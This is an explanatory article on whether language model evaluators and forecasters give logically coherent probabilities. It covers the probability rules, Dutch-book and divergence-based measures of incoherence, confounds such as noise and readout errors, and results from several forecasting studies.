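# Do language model evaluators give coherent probabilities to logically related judgments?

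## What does it mean for an evaluator's probabilities to be coherent?

A language model evaluator, or judge, is a language model that scores or labels a text, an answer or another model's conduct, or gives probabilities about it. Evaluators do work that human raters used to do, at a scale humans cannot reach. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a documentation checklist for such systems, distinguishes three main jobs: labelling data, helping to train other models, and grading their outputs. It also distinguishes several set-ups, including a single model, a "jury" of models, and a model with a human in the loop.

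An evaluator must often answer several logically related questions about the same case, such as whether an answer contains an error, whether it contains a numerical error, and whether it is correct, partly correct or wrong. The evaluator's probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them.

Pipelines use probabilities because a verdict alone gives them too little information to act on. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes the usual ways they do this. A pipeline may flag a claim based on a threshold for the probability of "yes", use expected loss to decide whether to escalate to a human, or combine several probabilities about the same case into one decision. For example, if accepting a wrong verdict is twenty times as bad as escalating, and escalation always produces the correct verdict, the pipeline should escalate whenever the chance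 of a wrong verdict exceeds one in twenty, or equivalently when the evaluator's confidence is below 0.95.

Using a more expensive model only for the cases where a cheaper one is uncertain can save a lot of money. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a hosted model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers and writes no text. Jev cost about 4 cents per thousand judgments, against about 12 dollars for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 3,744 of 4,850 benchmark items Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, and there the two models were right almost equally often (94.7% and 94.4%). On the remaining 1,106 items, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and Jev 67.7%. Keeping Jev's confident verdicts and using GPT-6 for the rest matched GPT-6's overall accuracy at a third of its fee. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a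 web search before a case is passed on. When a judge of factual answers is uncertain, it searches the web and judges again. If it is still uncertain, it abstains and flags the case for human review.

All of these designs treat the evaluator's numbers as quantities that one can compare, multiply and subtract. This is safe only if the numbers obey the rules of probability.

### The rules

Suppose an answer can contain only two kinds of error, a wrong number and a wrong citation. Then exactly one of four categories applies to it: no error, only a numerical error, only a citation error, or both. A set of categories of which exactly one applies is called a partition. Suppose an evaluator gives these four categories the probabilities 0.60, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10.

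An event is anything that may or may not be true of the case, such as "the answer contains a numerical error". Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the descriptions that make it true, here 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The complement of an event is the event that it does not occur. Two categories are nested if one contains the other, as the category of errors contains numerical errors. They overlap if a case can belong to both but neither contains the other. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A assuming B holds. Every rule below follows from adding the same four probabilities.

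| Relation | Rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | error 0.40, no error 0.60 |
| Partition | the probabilities sum to 1 | 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 |
| A nested inside B | P(A) ≤ P(B) | numerical error 0.25, any error 0.40 |
| Overlap | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Conditional probability | P(A \| B) = P(A and B) / P(B) | numerical, given an error: 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 |
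| Total probability | P(A) = sum of P(B) × P(A \| B) over a partition | 0.40 × 0.625 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.25 |

The overlap rule subtracts P(A and B) because adding the two categories counts an answer with both errors twice. When categories cannot overlap, the probability of a broad category is the sum of the probabilities of its narrow ones. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) uses this to test classifiers that sort requests first into broad domains and then into specific intents. Even if the evaluator is never asked for P(A and B), P(A or B) must be at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum.

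The law of total probability, in the last row, matters most when a judgment depends on something the evaluator cannot see. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gives models a short record, such as a news source's past reports, and asks in separate calls how probable a claim is, how probable it is that the source is careful, and how probable the claim would be if the source were careful or careless. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives a probability of 0.70 that the source is careful, and gives the claim 0.90 if the source is careful and 0.40 if it is careless. These answers imply a probability of 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.75 for the claim. If the model gives 0.60 when asked directly, the result depends on whether someone breaks the question into parts.

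The rules apply only if the questions are related in the way they appear to be. For example, an evaluator might count an answer with one small mistake as both "correct" and "partly correct". Those two categories then overlap, so their probabilities can sum to more than 1 without being incoherent. Li, He and Li guard against this by opening every question with a paragraph that defines the three possible labels and states that exactly one applies.

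### Two incoherent evaluators

Suppose an evaluator is told that the labels "correct", "partly correct" and "wrong" are mutually exclusive, and is then asked separately for the probability that each applies to the same answer. It gives 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25. Each probability is plausible by itself, but they sum to 1.20, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive labels cannot sum to more than 1.

Now let a pipeline accept any answer whose probability of being correct is at least 0.5. The direct reply, 0.55, gets the answer accepted. The other two replies leave only 1 − 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.35 for "correct", and on that figure the pipeline should reject it. The outcome turns on which question an engineer chose to ask. (Anyone who accepted bets at all three probabilities would also face a certain loss, the "Dutch book" that gives one way of measuring incoherence.)

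Another evaluator gives "contains an error" a probability of 0.30 and "contains a numerical error" 0.40. Every numerical error is an error, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. With a threshold of 0.35, the pipeline flags the answer for a numerical error but not for containing an error. A reviewer who checks only the answers flagged for containing an error will miss it. If this happens often enough, the weekly count will show more answers with numerical errors than answers with errors.

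Changing the threshold can make the evaluator's two verdicts consistent, but the probabilities still contradict each other. At a threshold of 0.50 the evaluator clears the answer on both counts, and at 0.25 it flags both. The contradiction also doesn't show which probability is wrong, since 0.30 may be too low, 0.40 may be too high, or both may be off. We can tell that at least one probability in an incoherent set is wrong even if we don't know whether the answer contains an error.

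### Accuracy, calibration and stability

Coherence is easy to confuse with other virtues, and an evaluator can have any of them without the rest.

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. An evaluator that gives a correct answer 0.05 for "correct", 0.15 for "partly correct" and 0.80 for "wrong" is coherent but badly mistaken. The evaluator that gives the same answer 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25 is accurate on this answer, because it ranks the true label first, but it is incoherent because its probabilities sum to 1.20.

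An evaluator is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events occur across many cases. For example, if it gives each of many answers a 0.80 probability of containing an error, about 80% of them should contain one. Because calibration averages over cases, an evaluator can be calibrated on each question separately and still give conflicting probabilities for a single case. Suppose 40 of 100 answers contain an error, and 20 of those contain a numerical error. An evaluator that gives every answer a 0.40 probability of containing an error is calibrated on that question. If it gives a 0.50 probability of a numerical error to 40 answers, including all 20 that have one, and zero to the other 60, it is calibrated on that question too. But for those 40 answers, it rates a numerical error (0.50) as more probable than an error of any kind (0.40).

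Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) extend this criticism in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. A system that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence has zero calibration error, but its confidence does not distinguish questions it answers well from those it answers by luck. Its calibration also holds only for the mix of questions used to measure it. If the test includes only questions the system gets wrong, the same constant confidence is entirely overconfidence.

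Coherence and calibration overlap when exactly one of three labels applies. The three probabilities must then average 1/3, and across any collection of cases, one third of the three statements are true. An evaluator that separately gives 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25, which average 0.40, is therefore incoherent, and if its replies routinely average 0.40, it is also miscalibrated. Li, He and Li point out that this kind of bias can be detected without correct labels. A coherence check also detects variation between cases, with probabilities too high in some and too low in others, that a calibration report averages out.

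An evaluator is stable if it gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reran two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on unchanged pairs of responses, and each reversed its choice about 14% of the time. This noise can look like incoherence. If an evaluator's replies average 0.42 for "contains an error" and 0.38 for "contains a numerical error", a single reading might be 0.37 and 0.41, which wrongly makes the numerical error more likely than any error at all. Averaging several readings would remove the violation. But an evaluator that gives 0.30 and 0.40 on every run is perfectly stable and still incoherent, so averaging doesn't help. Potash distinguishes noise from lasting incoherence by asking some questions in three wordings. Noise scatters the discrepancy around zero, while lasting incoherence keeps it away from zero in every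 wording.

Stability is a weak guide to accuracy as well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, concludes that its judges gave precise scores but that each judge erred in its own direction, so repeating the scoring made the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Much of the variation between repeats came from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports agreement between repeated scores separately from agreement with human raters. The *LLJ Cards* checklist also has separate entries for validity (whether the scores measure what they should) and reliability. None of its 45 questions covers whether answers to logically related questions are consistent with each other.

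### The uninformative evaluator and the Brier score

An evaluator's probabilities can be coherent without being informative about the item being judged. Li, He and Li acknowledge this limit of their method. An evaluator that gives 1/3 to each of three labels and 2/3 to each label's complement, whatever item it is shown, would satisfy every identity they check. Coherence therefore has to be considered together with a measure of how close the probabilities are to the truth.

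The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. For several labels, one adds or averages the squared differences. Lower scores are better. The score summed over a partition ranges from 0 to 2 if the probabilities sum to 1.

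The evaluator that always gives each label a probability of 1/3 scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.667 on every case. The evaluator with 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25 scores 0.425 if the answer is correct, 0.725 if it is partly correct and 1.025 if it is wrong, so it beats the first evaluator only when the label it rates most probable is the true one. A coherent and well-informed evaluator that gives a correct answer 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 scores 0.065.

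Squaring the error removes any incentive to exaggerate. Suppose an event has a true chance p and the evaluator states q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The evaluator can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so stating the true chance always minimizes the expected score. Some studies sum the score over labels and others average it, so a score of 0.2 can mean quite different things in different studies.

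### How a probability is read from a model

Anyone who uses a language model to estimate the probability that an answer contains an error must choose a readout, which is a method for getting that number from the model. Two readouts are common.

The first-token probability comes from the probabilities a model computes for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that it could write first in its answer. Li, He and Li tell the model to answer with one word, yes or no. They add up the probabilities of the tokens that spell each word, then divide the total for "yes" by the sum of the two totals. If "yes" has 0.36, "no" has 0.54 and everything else has 0.10, the first-token probability of "yes" is 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40.

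Alternatively, the model can write its probability as a number. Li, He and Li ask for a probability for "yes" and one for "no" in a fixed format. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) asks for a likelihood from 0 to 100. It also tries a hybrid in which the model writes a few sentences of reasoning before the experimenters read the token probability.

Dividing by the total guarantees that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to one question sum to 1, as do those of the options in a multiple-choice question. It doesn't guarantee that answers to different questions are consistent. For example, the probability of "yes" to "Is the answer correct?" can differ from the probability of "no" to "Is the answer not correct?" Similarly, three separate questions can yield 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25, which sum to 1.20, while the probabilities for one question with three options must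 sum to 1.

Reading a verdict from the probabilities of a model's first token has its own faults. A model told to give only a verdict may be about to start with something else. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small open models choose the better of two responses. On one benchmark, three Qwen3 models would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Reading the verdict from the first token anyway gave a result that reversed on 89.7% of those pairs when the two responses swapped places, compared with 47.5% when the model wrote out its answer. Overall accuracy barely changed in most of their tests, so checking accuracy would have missed the problem. The method also cannot be used on many commercial models, because their providers do not expose token probabilities.

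Any model can write its probabilities as numbers, but these can be coarse. In the experiment of Li, He and Li, 960 written probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B took only eight distinct values, and 70% of the probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.05. The direction of the incoherence also depended on the readout. For a statement and its negation, the same model's first-token probabilities summed to less than 1 on average, while its written probabilities summed to more than 1.

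## How is incoherence measured?

The simplest measure of incoherence is how far the answers depart from a single rule. For a statement and its negation, the gap is |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|. For a partition, it is the difference between the sum of the probabilities and 1, which is 0.20 for the evaluator that gives "correct", "partly correct" and "wrong" probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25. A nested pair breaks its rule only when the narrow category gets a higher probability than the broad one, and the gap is the amount of the excess. The evaluator that gives "contains an error" 0.30 and "contains a numerical error" 0.40 has a gap of 0.10.

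For negation pairs, Li and colleagues report the mean absolute gap, which measures the size of the violations, and the mean signed gap, which shows their direction. If two pairs have gaps of +0.10 and −0.10, the mean absolute gap is 0.10 and the mean signed gap is zero. They also count the pairs in which both answers fall on the same side of 0.5, because a pipeline with its threshold there would accept both a statement and its negation, or reject both. Answers of 0.51 and 0.52 both pass the threshold even though their gap is only 0.03, while answers of 0.95 and 0.30 have a gap of 0.25 but lead to opposite verdicts.

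Potash measures gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In the earlier example, the model directly gives a claim from a news source a probability of 0.60, but its other answers imply 0.75. The log-odds are 0.41 and 1.10, so the residual is 0.41 − 1.10 = −0.69. On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a move from 33% to 50%.

### Violations that appear only jointly

Most coherence tests of language models check one rule at a time. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules, each linking two to four questions. The rules include negation, paraphrase, implication, "and", "or" and several for conditional probabilities. Each result is easy to interpret, but a set of answers can pass every applicable check and still be incoherent.

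Suppose an evaluator gives a numerical error, a citation error and a reasoning error a probability of 0.5 each. It also gives each pair of errors a probability of 0 of appearing in the same answer. The probabilities for any two of the errors are coherent, because two mutually exclusive errors can each have a probability of 0.5. But if no two of the three errors can occur together, the three errors' probabilities can sum to at most 1, and here they sum to 1.5. Removing any one of the six probabilities resolves the conflict, because some probability distribution then fits the other five.

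One could add a rule for this case, but larger sets of questions would need more rules. A general measure has to use all the answers at once.

### De Finetti's theorem and the linear program

A 1937 theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti states that probabilities for a finite list of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets that profits whatever happens. One can therefore test a model for incoherence by looking for such bets against its answers, without knowing the correct answers. Isaiah Andrews proposed this test in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), and Andrews and Sarkar (2026) carried it out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve exactly.

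A bet of size b on an event costs b times the stated probability and pays b if the event occurs. The seller of a bet collects that price and pays out b if the event occurs. Multiplying every bet by ten multiplies the profit by ten, so the raw profit from a Dutch book has no upper limit. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) records only whether a Dutch book exists. Andrews and Sarkar instead cap the total size of the bets, bought and sold, at 1. The arbitrage profit is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee under this cap.

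The first step in computing it is to list the finest outcomes that the events distinguish. The nested pair has three: the answer contains no error, only non-numerical errors, or a numerical error. The next step is to build a matrix M with a row for each event and a column for each outcome. An entry is 1 if the outcome makes the event true and 0 otherwise.

| | No error | Only other errors | Numerical error |
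|---|---|---|---|
| "Contains an error" (stated 0.30) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Contains a numerical error" (stated 0.40) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Profit from the best bets | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

If pᵢ is the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the size of the bet on it (negative for a sale), the profit in outcome j is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all events. The program looks for the bets that make the smallest of these profits as large as possible:

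maximize over b: minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

One can make the problem linear by adding a variable t for the guaranteed profit, requiring the profit in every outcome to be at least t, and splitting each bet into a bought part and a sold part. A solver then maximizes t.

For the nested pair, the best strategy is to buy half a unit of "contains an error" for 0.15 and sell half a unit of "contains a numerical error" for 0.20, which puts the bettor 0.05 ahead up front. If the answer has no error, neither bet pays. If it has a numerical error, the two payments of 0.50 cancel. If it has only some other error, the bettor collects another 0.50. The arbitrage profit is the guaranteed gain of 0.05, which is half the 0.10 difference between the two probabilities.

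Exactly one of the three labels is true in each outcome, so M has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The bettor sells a third of a unit of each label and collects (0.55 + 0.40 + 0.25)/3 = 0.40. Whichever label is true, the bettor pays out one third and keeps 0.20/3 = 0.067.

The winning bets also show which answers conflict. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar's data, a model gave probabilities for 14 statements about a stock's return on the next day. It put the chance of a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations at 0.4000, between 0 and 1 at 0.3833, and between −1 and 1 at 0.8167. The program bought a third of a unit of each narrow range and sold a third of a unit of the wide one, for a profit of 0.0111. It placed no bets on the other 11 statements.

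### Why the profit is also a distance

The arbitrage profit can also be defined without betting, as the smallest amount t such that moving each answer by at most t can make the answers coherent. The nested pair becomes coherent if both probabilities move by 0.05, to 0.35. The three labels become coherent if each falls by 0.067, to 0.483, 0.333 and 0.183. These distances equal the profits calculated above.

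One half of the proof shows that no Dutch book can guarantee more than the largest difference between the stated probabilities p and the closest coherent set. Let π be any probability distribution over the outcomes, so that Mπ is the coherent set of probabilities it produces. A bettor's guaranteed profit is the profit in the worst outcome, so it cannot exceed the average profit under π, which is Σᵢ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ). The bets have a total size of at most 1, so this sum cannot exceed the largest difference between Mπ and p. This is true for every π, including the one that produces the closest coherent set.

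The other half shows that some set of bets reaches this limit. Imagine that the bettor picks b to raise the average profit and an opponent picks π to lower it. The average is linear in each choice, and both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets. Under these conditions the minimax theorem says that the order of the choices makes no difference, which gives

max_b min_π b·(Mπ − p) = min_π max_b b·(Mπ − p) = min_π ‖Mπ − p‖∞.

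The last expression is the smallest possible value of the largest single difference. De Finetti's theorem follows, since the distance is zero exactly when the stated probabilities are coherent. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives essentially the same proof and credits the result to work dating back to at least 2002.

De Finetti also stated the theorem geometrically, as *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) recounts. Each column of M is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and the coherent set consists of all weighted averages of these points. For the nested pair, this set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the evaluator's answers, (0.30, 0.40), lie just outside its diagonal side. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe the tetrahedron formed by the coherent probabilities of warm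 weather, rain, and both. Its four faces correspond to four inequalities, such as P(warm and rainy) ≤ P(rainy), and a point outside the tetrahedron violates at least one of them. Each inequality also describes a bet that would exploit probabilities that violate it.

Comparing models by arbitrage profit is fair only if they answer the same questions. Adding a question can never lower the profit, so a longer questionnaire can make the same model look worse. The profit also reflects only the worst conflict. If two groups of questions have no logical connection, their joint profit is the larger of the two groups' profits, so an evaluator with one contradiction can score the same as one with fifty. Because total bets are capped, a conflict shared by many answers yields a smaller profit. For example, an excess of 0.20 over three labels yields 0.067, but over ten labels it usually yields 0.02.

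### Other distances

Other measures also compare the stated probabilities with the closest coherent ones, but define closeness differently. Squared distance adds up the squares of the changes, so it counts every conflict and gives large changes the most weight. Hess and Levine study a family of such measures, including one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single event with stated probability q and candidate probability p, this divergence is

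p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence between q and p is the extra surprise expected from relying on q if the true probability is p, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Incoherence is the smallest total divergence that any coherent set of probabilities p can achieve. Hess and Levine also use a version with p and q swapped. This version suits estimates that are frequencies from independent observations, because minimizing it yields the coherent probabilities that make those observations most likely.

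Paleka and colleagues arrive at a logarithmic measure through betting. They treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a market maker who changes the price as people trade. A trader who moves an event's price from q to p earns ln p − ln q if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. This keeps the profit finite without a cap on the bets. If a model gives a statement 0.50 and its negation 0.60, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and gains 0.0102 whichever is true. For a negation pair with stated probabilities a and b, the guaranteed profit is

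−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the same pair gives the same formula. For any set of unconditional yes-or-no questions, the minimum divergence equals the largest profit the trader can guarantee. The trader gains at least this much in every outcome by moving prices to the closest coherent probabilities. No trade can guarantee more, because a trade's average profit under those probabilities is never larger than the minimum divergence.

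The measures differ most in how they treat probabilities near 0 and 1. The table compares two negation pairs whose probabilities each add up to a total 0.10 away from 1.

| Measure | Answers 0.50 and 0.60 | Answers 0.89 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Arbitrage profit per unit stake | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Squared distance | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Swapped Kullback–Leibler | 0.010 | 0.051 |
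| Kullback–Leibler, or logarithmic market maker | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.41 | 2.50 |

The absolute gap, the arbitrage profit and the squared distance are the same for both pairs. The logarithmic measures are five to six times as large for the second pair, and the log-odds gap grows most. An evaluator that gives probability 1 to both a statement and its negation has an infinite Kullback–Leibler score, but a score of 1.39 if the divergence's arguments are swapped.

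Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the market-maker profit is 0.01 or more. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster who gives the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. The nested evaluator, with 0.30 and 0.40, scores 0.011 and narrowly fails. Smaller gaps are enough to fail when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For example, a model that gives a statement 0.01 and its negation 0.95 scores 0.016, although the two probabilities sum to just 0.04 less than 1.

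The choice of measure should depend on how the probabilities will be used. If a pipeline compares them with a threshold of 0.5, a difference between 0.01 and 0.05 doesn't affect the result, and the arbitrage profit is a sensible measure. If the event is a rare but severe failure, the same difference multiplies the expected harm by five, which a logarithmic measure reflects. However, a logarithmic measure is more sensitive to technical choices. Before taking log-odds, Li and colleagues raise probabilities below 0.01 to 0.01 and lower those above 0.99 to 0.99, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. When they moved the limits to 0.05 and 0.95, the difference between their two systems shrank from 1.74 to 1.24.

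### The cost of a full check

A linear program with few outcomes is easy to solve, but the number of outcomes can grow exponentially with the number of questions. Twenty logically independent yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰ possible outcomes, or about a million, and adding another doubles the number. Logical restrictions between the questions reduce the count, but finding which combinations of answers they allow can be hard. Dragonevskiy notes that deciding whether probabilities for an arbitrary list of logical statements are coherent is NP-complete. No known algorithm therefore solves every large case quickly.

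Limiting each check to a few events avoids the problem. Twenty questions contain 1,140 groups of three, and each group has at most eight outcomes. For a fixed group size, the total work grows only polynomially with the number of questions. Dragonevskiy shows that the largest profit found in small groups is a lower bound on the full arbitrage profit, and that it never falls as the groups get larger. But it can stay at zero until the groups are large. For the evaluator with three mutually exclusive errors at 0.5 each, every group of up to five answers yields zero profit, while all six together yield 0.083.

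For many evaluators, a full coherence check takes little computation because all the questions concern a short list of labels. Andrews and Sarkar sort each day's return into four ranges, so one day has four possible outcomes and four days have 256, no matter how many questions they ask. Statements from free text are harder to check because someone must also work out how they relate.

### What can fake or hide incoherence

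A nonzero measurement of incoherence shows that the recorded probabilities conflict, but not that the model would give conflicting probabilities again or that the questions meant what the experimenter intended.

Repeat noise, the variation between answers to the same question, inflates every measure here that cannot be negative, because absolute gaps above and below zero do not cancel. Li and colleagues estimate how large a gap noise alone could produce by asking every question twice. Suppose a statement and its negation get 0.37 and 0.66 the first time, and 0.41 and 0.65 the second. The sums are 1.03 and 1.06. Any lasting incoherence is present in both sums, so the difference of 0.03 comes from noise alone. The difference between two noisy sums varies √2 times as much as a single sum, so dividing by √2 gives 0.021. The average of these values over all pairs is the noise floor, the mean gap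 that a coherent system with the same noise would show. The correction is exact if the noise is independent and normally distributed, and approximate for answers that come in steps of 0.01. For the hosted model Jev, the floor was 0.013, about a fifth of the measured gap.

Averaging a model's repeated answers and then computing the arbitrage profit gives a result no higher than computing the profit for each run and averaging those profits. The reduction is small if the model rarely changes its answers. For the main model that Andrews and Sarkar studied, 95% of answers were identical in all five runs.

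The second metric of Paleka and colleagues allows for noise differently, dividing the gap by the standard deviation expected if the forecaster had estimated each probability from random samples. They set the number of samples at 400 for every model, however much its answers vary, so the metric applies a common tolerance and doesn't test whether a model's gap exceeds its own noise.

A model's answers also vary with wording. To estimate the part of the residual that persists across wordings, Potash takes questions asked in three wordings, squares each question's average residual, and subtracts one third of the variance between wordings, which is the noise left in an average of three. For example, residuals of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3 give a squared average of 0.040 and a correction of 0.023, which leaves 0.017. Potash then averages these values over many questions and takes the square root. Li and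 colleagues used one wording for each question form, and they caution that their negation gap may partly reflect wording. Jev's answers to "the label is not X" and "the label is Y or Z", which mean the same thing when X, Y and Z are the only labels, differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its negation gap of 0.064. Giving different probabilities to equivalent wordings is also incoherent, but it is a different fault from mishandling negation.

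Rounding to four decimals moves each answer by at most 0.00005, so by the distance interpretation it can add at most that much to the arbitrage profit. With two decimals, the limit is 0.005. Rounding can also hide incoherence, because a model that nearly always writes 0.05 or 0.95 will often satisfy the negation rule exactly, even when more precise answers might have violated it.

Very confident answers hide incoherence, because an evaluator that is certain of one outcome in every case is always coherent. Dragonevskiy found that one 7-billion-parameter model had almost no measured incoherence but was almost maximally confident on most items, and concluded that the low incoherence score was partly due to that confidence. To limit this problem, Potash uses only questions whose exact answer lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and Li and colleagues compare two systems on pairs where both give the statement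 a similar probability. Studies should at least report the confidence of the answers as well as their coherence.

Errors in reading a model's answers can create contradictions unrelated to its judgment. In one of Dragonevskiy's experiments, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the recorded answers. In another setting, a template for reasoning models occupied the token from which the experiment read the answer. A filter that checked whether enough probability fell on valid answers missed both faults. Dragonevskiy found them only by comparing the probabilities that the same statement received in different question formats.

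Questions can also lack the logical relation that a rule assumes, as when supposedly exclusive labels overlap. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write logically related forecasting questions, then used another model call to reject sets that didn't fit, for instance because the detailed conditions of a "negation" were not the opposite of the original's. People don't use "if A, then B" as formal logic does, so Dragonevskiy treats tests built on such sentences as exploratory only. An evaluator's rubric can also change how two judgments are related. Suppose that, under a rubric, an evaluator must ignore trivial slips when judging whether an answer "contains an error", but must mark every wrong digit as a "numerical error". An answer can then have a numerical error without counting as one that contains an error, so probabilities of 0.30 for "contains an error" and 0.40 for "numerical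 error" may be coherent.

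## Do language models break the probability rules when they forecast?

In every study described here, language models broke at least some of the probability rules. In the largest comparison, the size of the violations varied a hundredfold between models, and for a single model, an irrelevant remark in the prompt could make them about ten times larger. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a paper on refining model forecasts, treats incoherence as normal because people ask about each event in a separate query and nothing makes the answers consistent with each other.

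### Early tests

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained 60 small models from scratch on an artificial language that could only state which of two objects comes first in an order. Fifteen simulated authors wrote each set of training texts. Each author was consistent, but they disagreed with one another about part of the order. The researchers hid the word for "before" or "after" in a sentence and recorded the probability the model gave to each of the two words.

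Before further training, the models gave a sentence and its negation probabilities that summed to about 1. The method nearly guarantees this result, because it compares the probabilities of two words that could fill the same blank. However, the models broke rules that link separate queries. The probability they gave a statement changed with the order in which the prompt listed the evidence, and P(A | B) × P(B) often differed from P(B | A) × P(A), although both should equal P(A and B). These violations shrank when the models trained further on text they had generated themselves.

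Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested the general-purpose models GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England on a random day in 2025 and half about political and social developments. For each pair, they asked separately for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A and not B" and "B and not A". They then combined the answers into eight expressions that equal zero if the probabilities are coherent. One is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which has two positive and two negative terms. Another is P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B), which has two positive terms and one negative.

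The deviations depended on this balance of signs. Expressions with equal numbers of positive and negative terms averaged close to zero, those with one extra positive term averaged above zero, and those with two extra averaged higher still. Psychologists had already found the same pattern in people. A pull on every answer toward 0.5 would produce this pattern. Suppose the coherent probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.1 for "A and B" and 0.4 for "A or B". If each answer moves a fifth of the way to 0.5, these become 0.34, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.42, and the first expression is still zero. The probability of "B and not A" rises from 0.1 to 0.18, so the second expression becomes 0.34 + 0.18 − 0.42 = 0.10. Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian sampler, an explanation from psychology that produces such a pull.

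The researchers also asked each question five times. Answers varied most when they averaged around 0.5 and least near 0 and 1. The larger models' answers varied less and brought the eight expressions closer to zero, but none of these models was coherent.

### Ten rules on real forecasting questions

Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, and their outcomes were known by late August 2024. A language model combined the questions into logically related sets, 500 for each of the ten rules. The forecasters were eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Most answered every set, one question at a time.

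The table shows seven of the ten checks. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. A set fails if the market-maker profit is at least 0.01. For a negation pair with probabilities near 0.5, that is roughly a gap of 0.10 between their sum and 1. The correlations are between market-maker profit and Brier score across forecasters, so a positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

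| Check | Failures, site questions | Failures, news questions | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "And" | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "Or" | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional probability | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Total probability | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

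Part of the difference in failure rates arises because some rules are easier to satisfy by chance. Implication only requires P(A) ≤ P(B), which random answers would satisfy half the time, while the two probabilities in a negation pair must add up to 1.

In the paraphrase row, o1-mini gave clearly different probabilities to two wordings of the same question more than half the time. Its failures on negation pairs may therefore have had little to do with negation, since rewording a question, or perhaps just asking it again, was enough to produce gaps of that size.

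The consistency checks predicted forecasting accuracy somewhat better than MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and they needed no answer key. For all ten checks combined, the correlation between market-maker profit and Brier score was 0.62 on the site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. With a second metric, which allows for sampling noise, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. The models' error rates on MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores.

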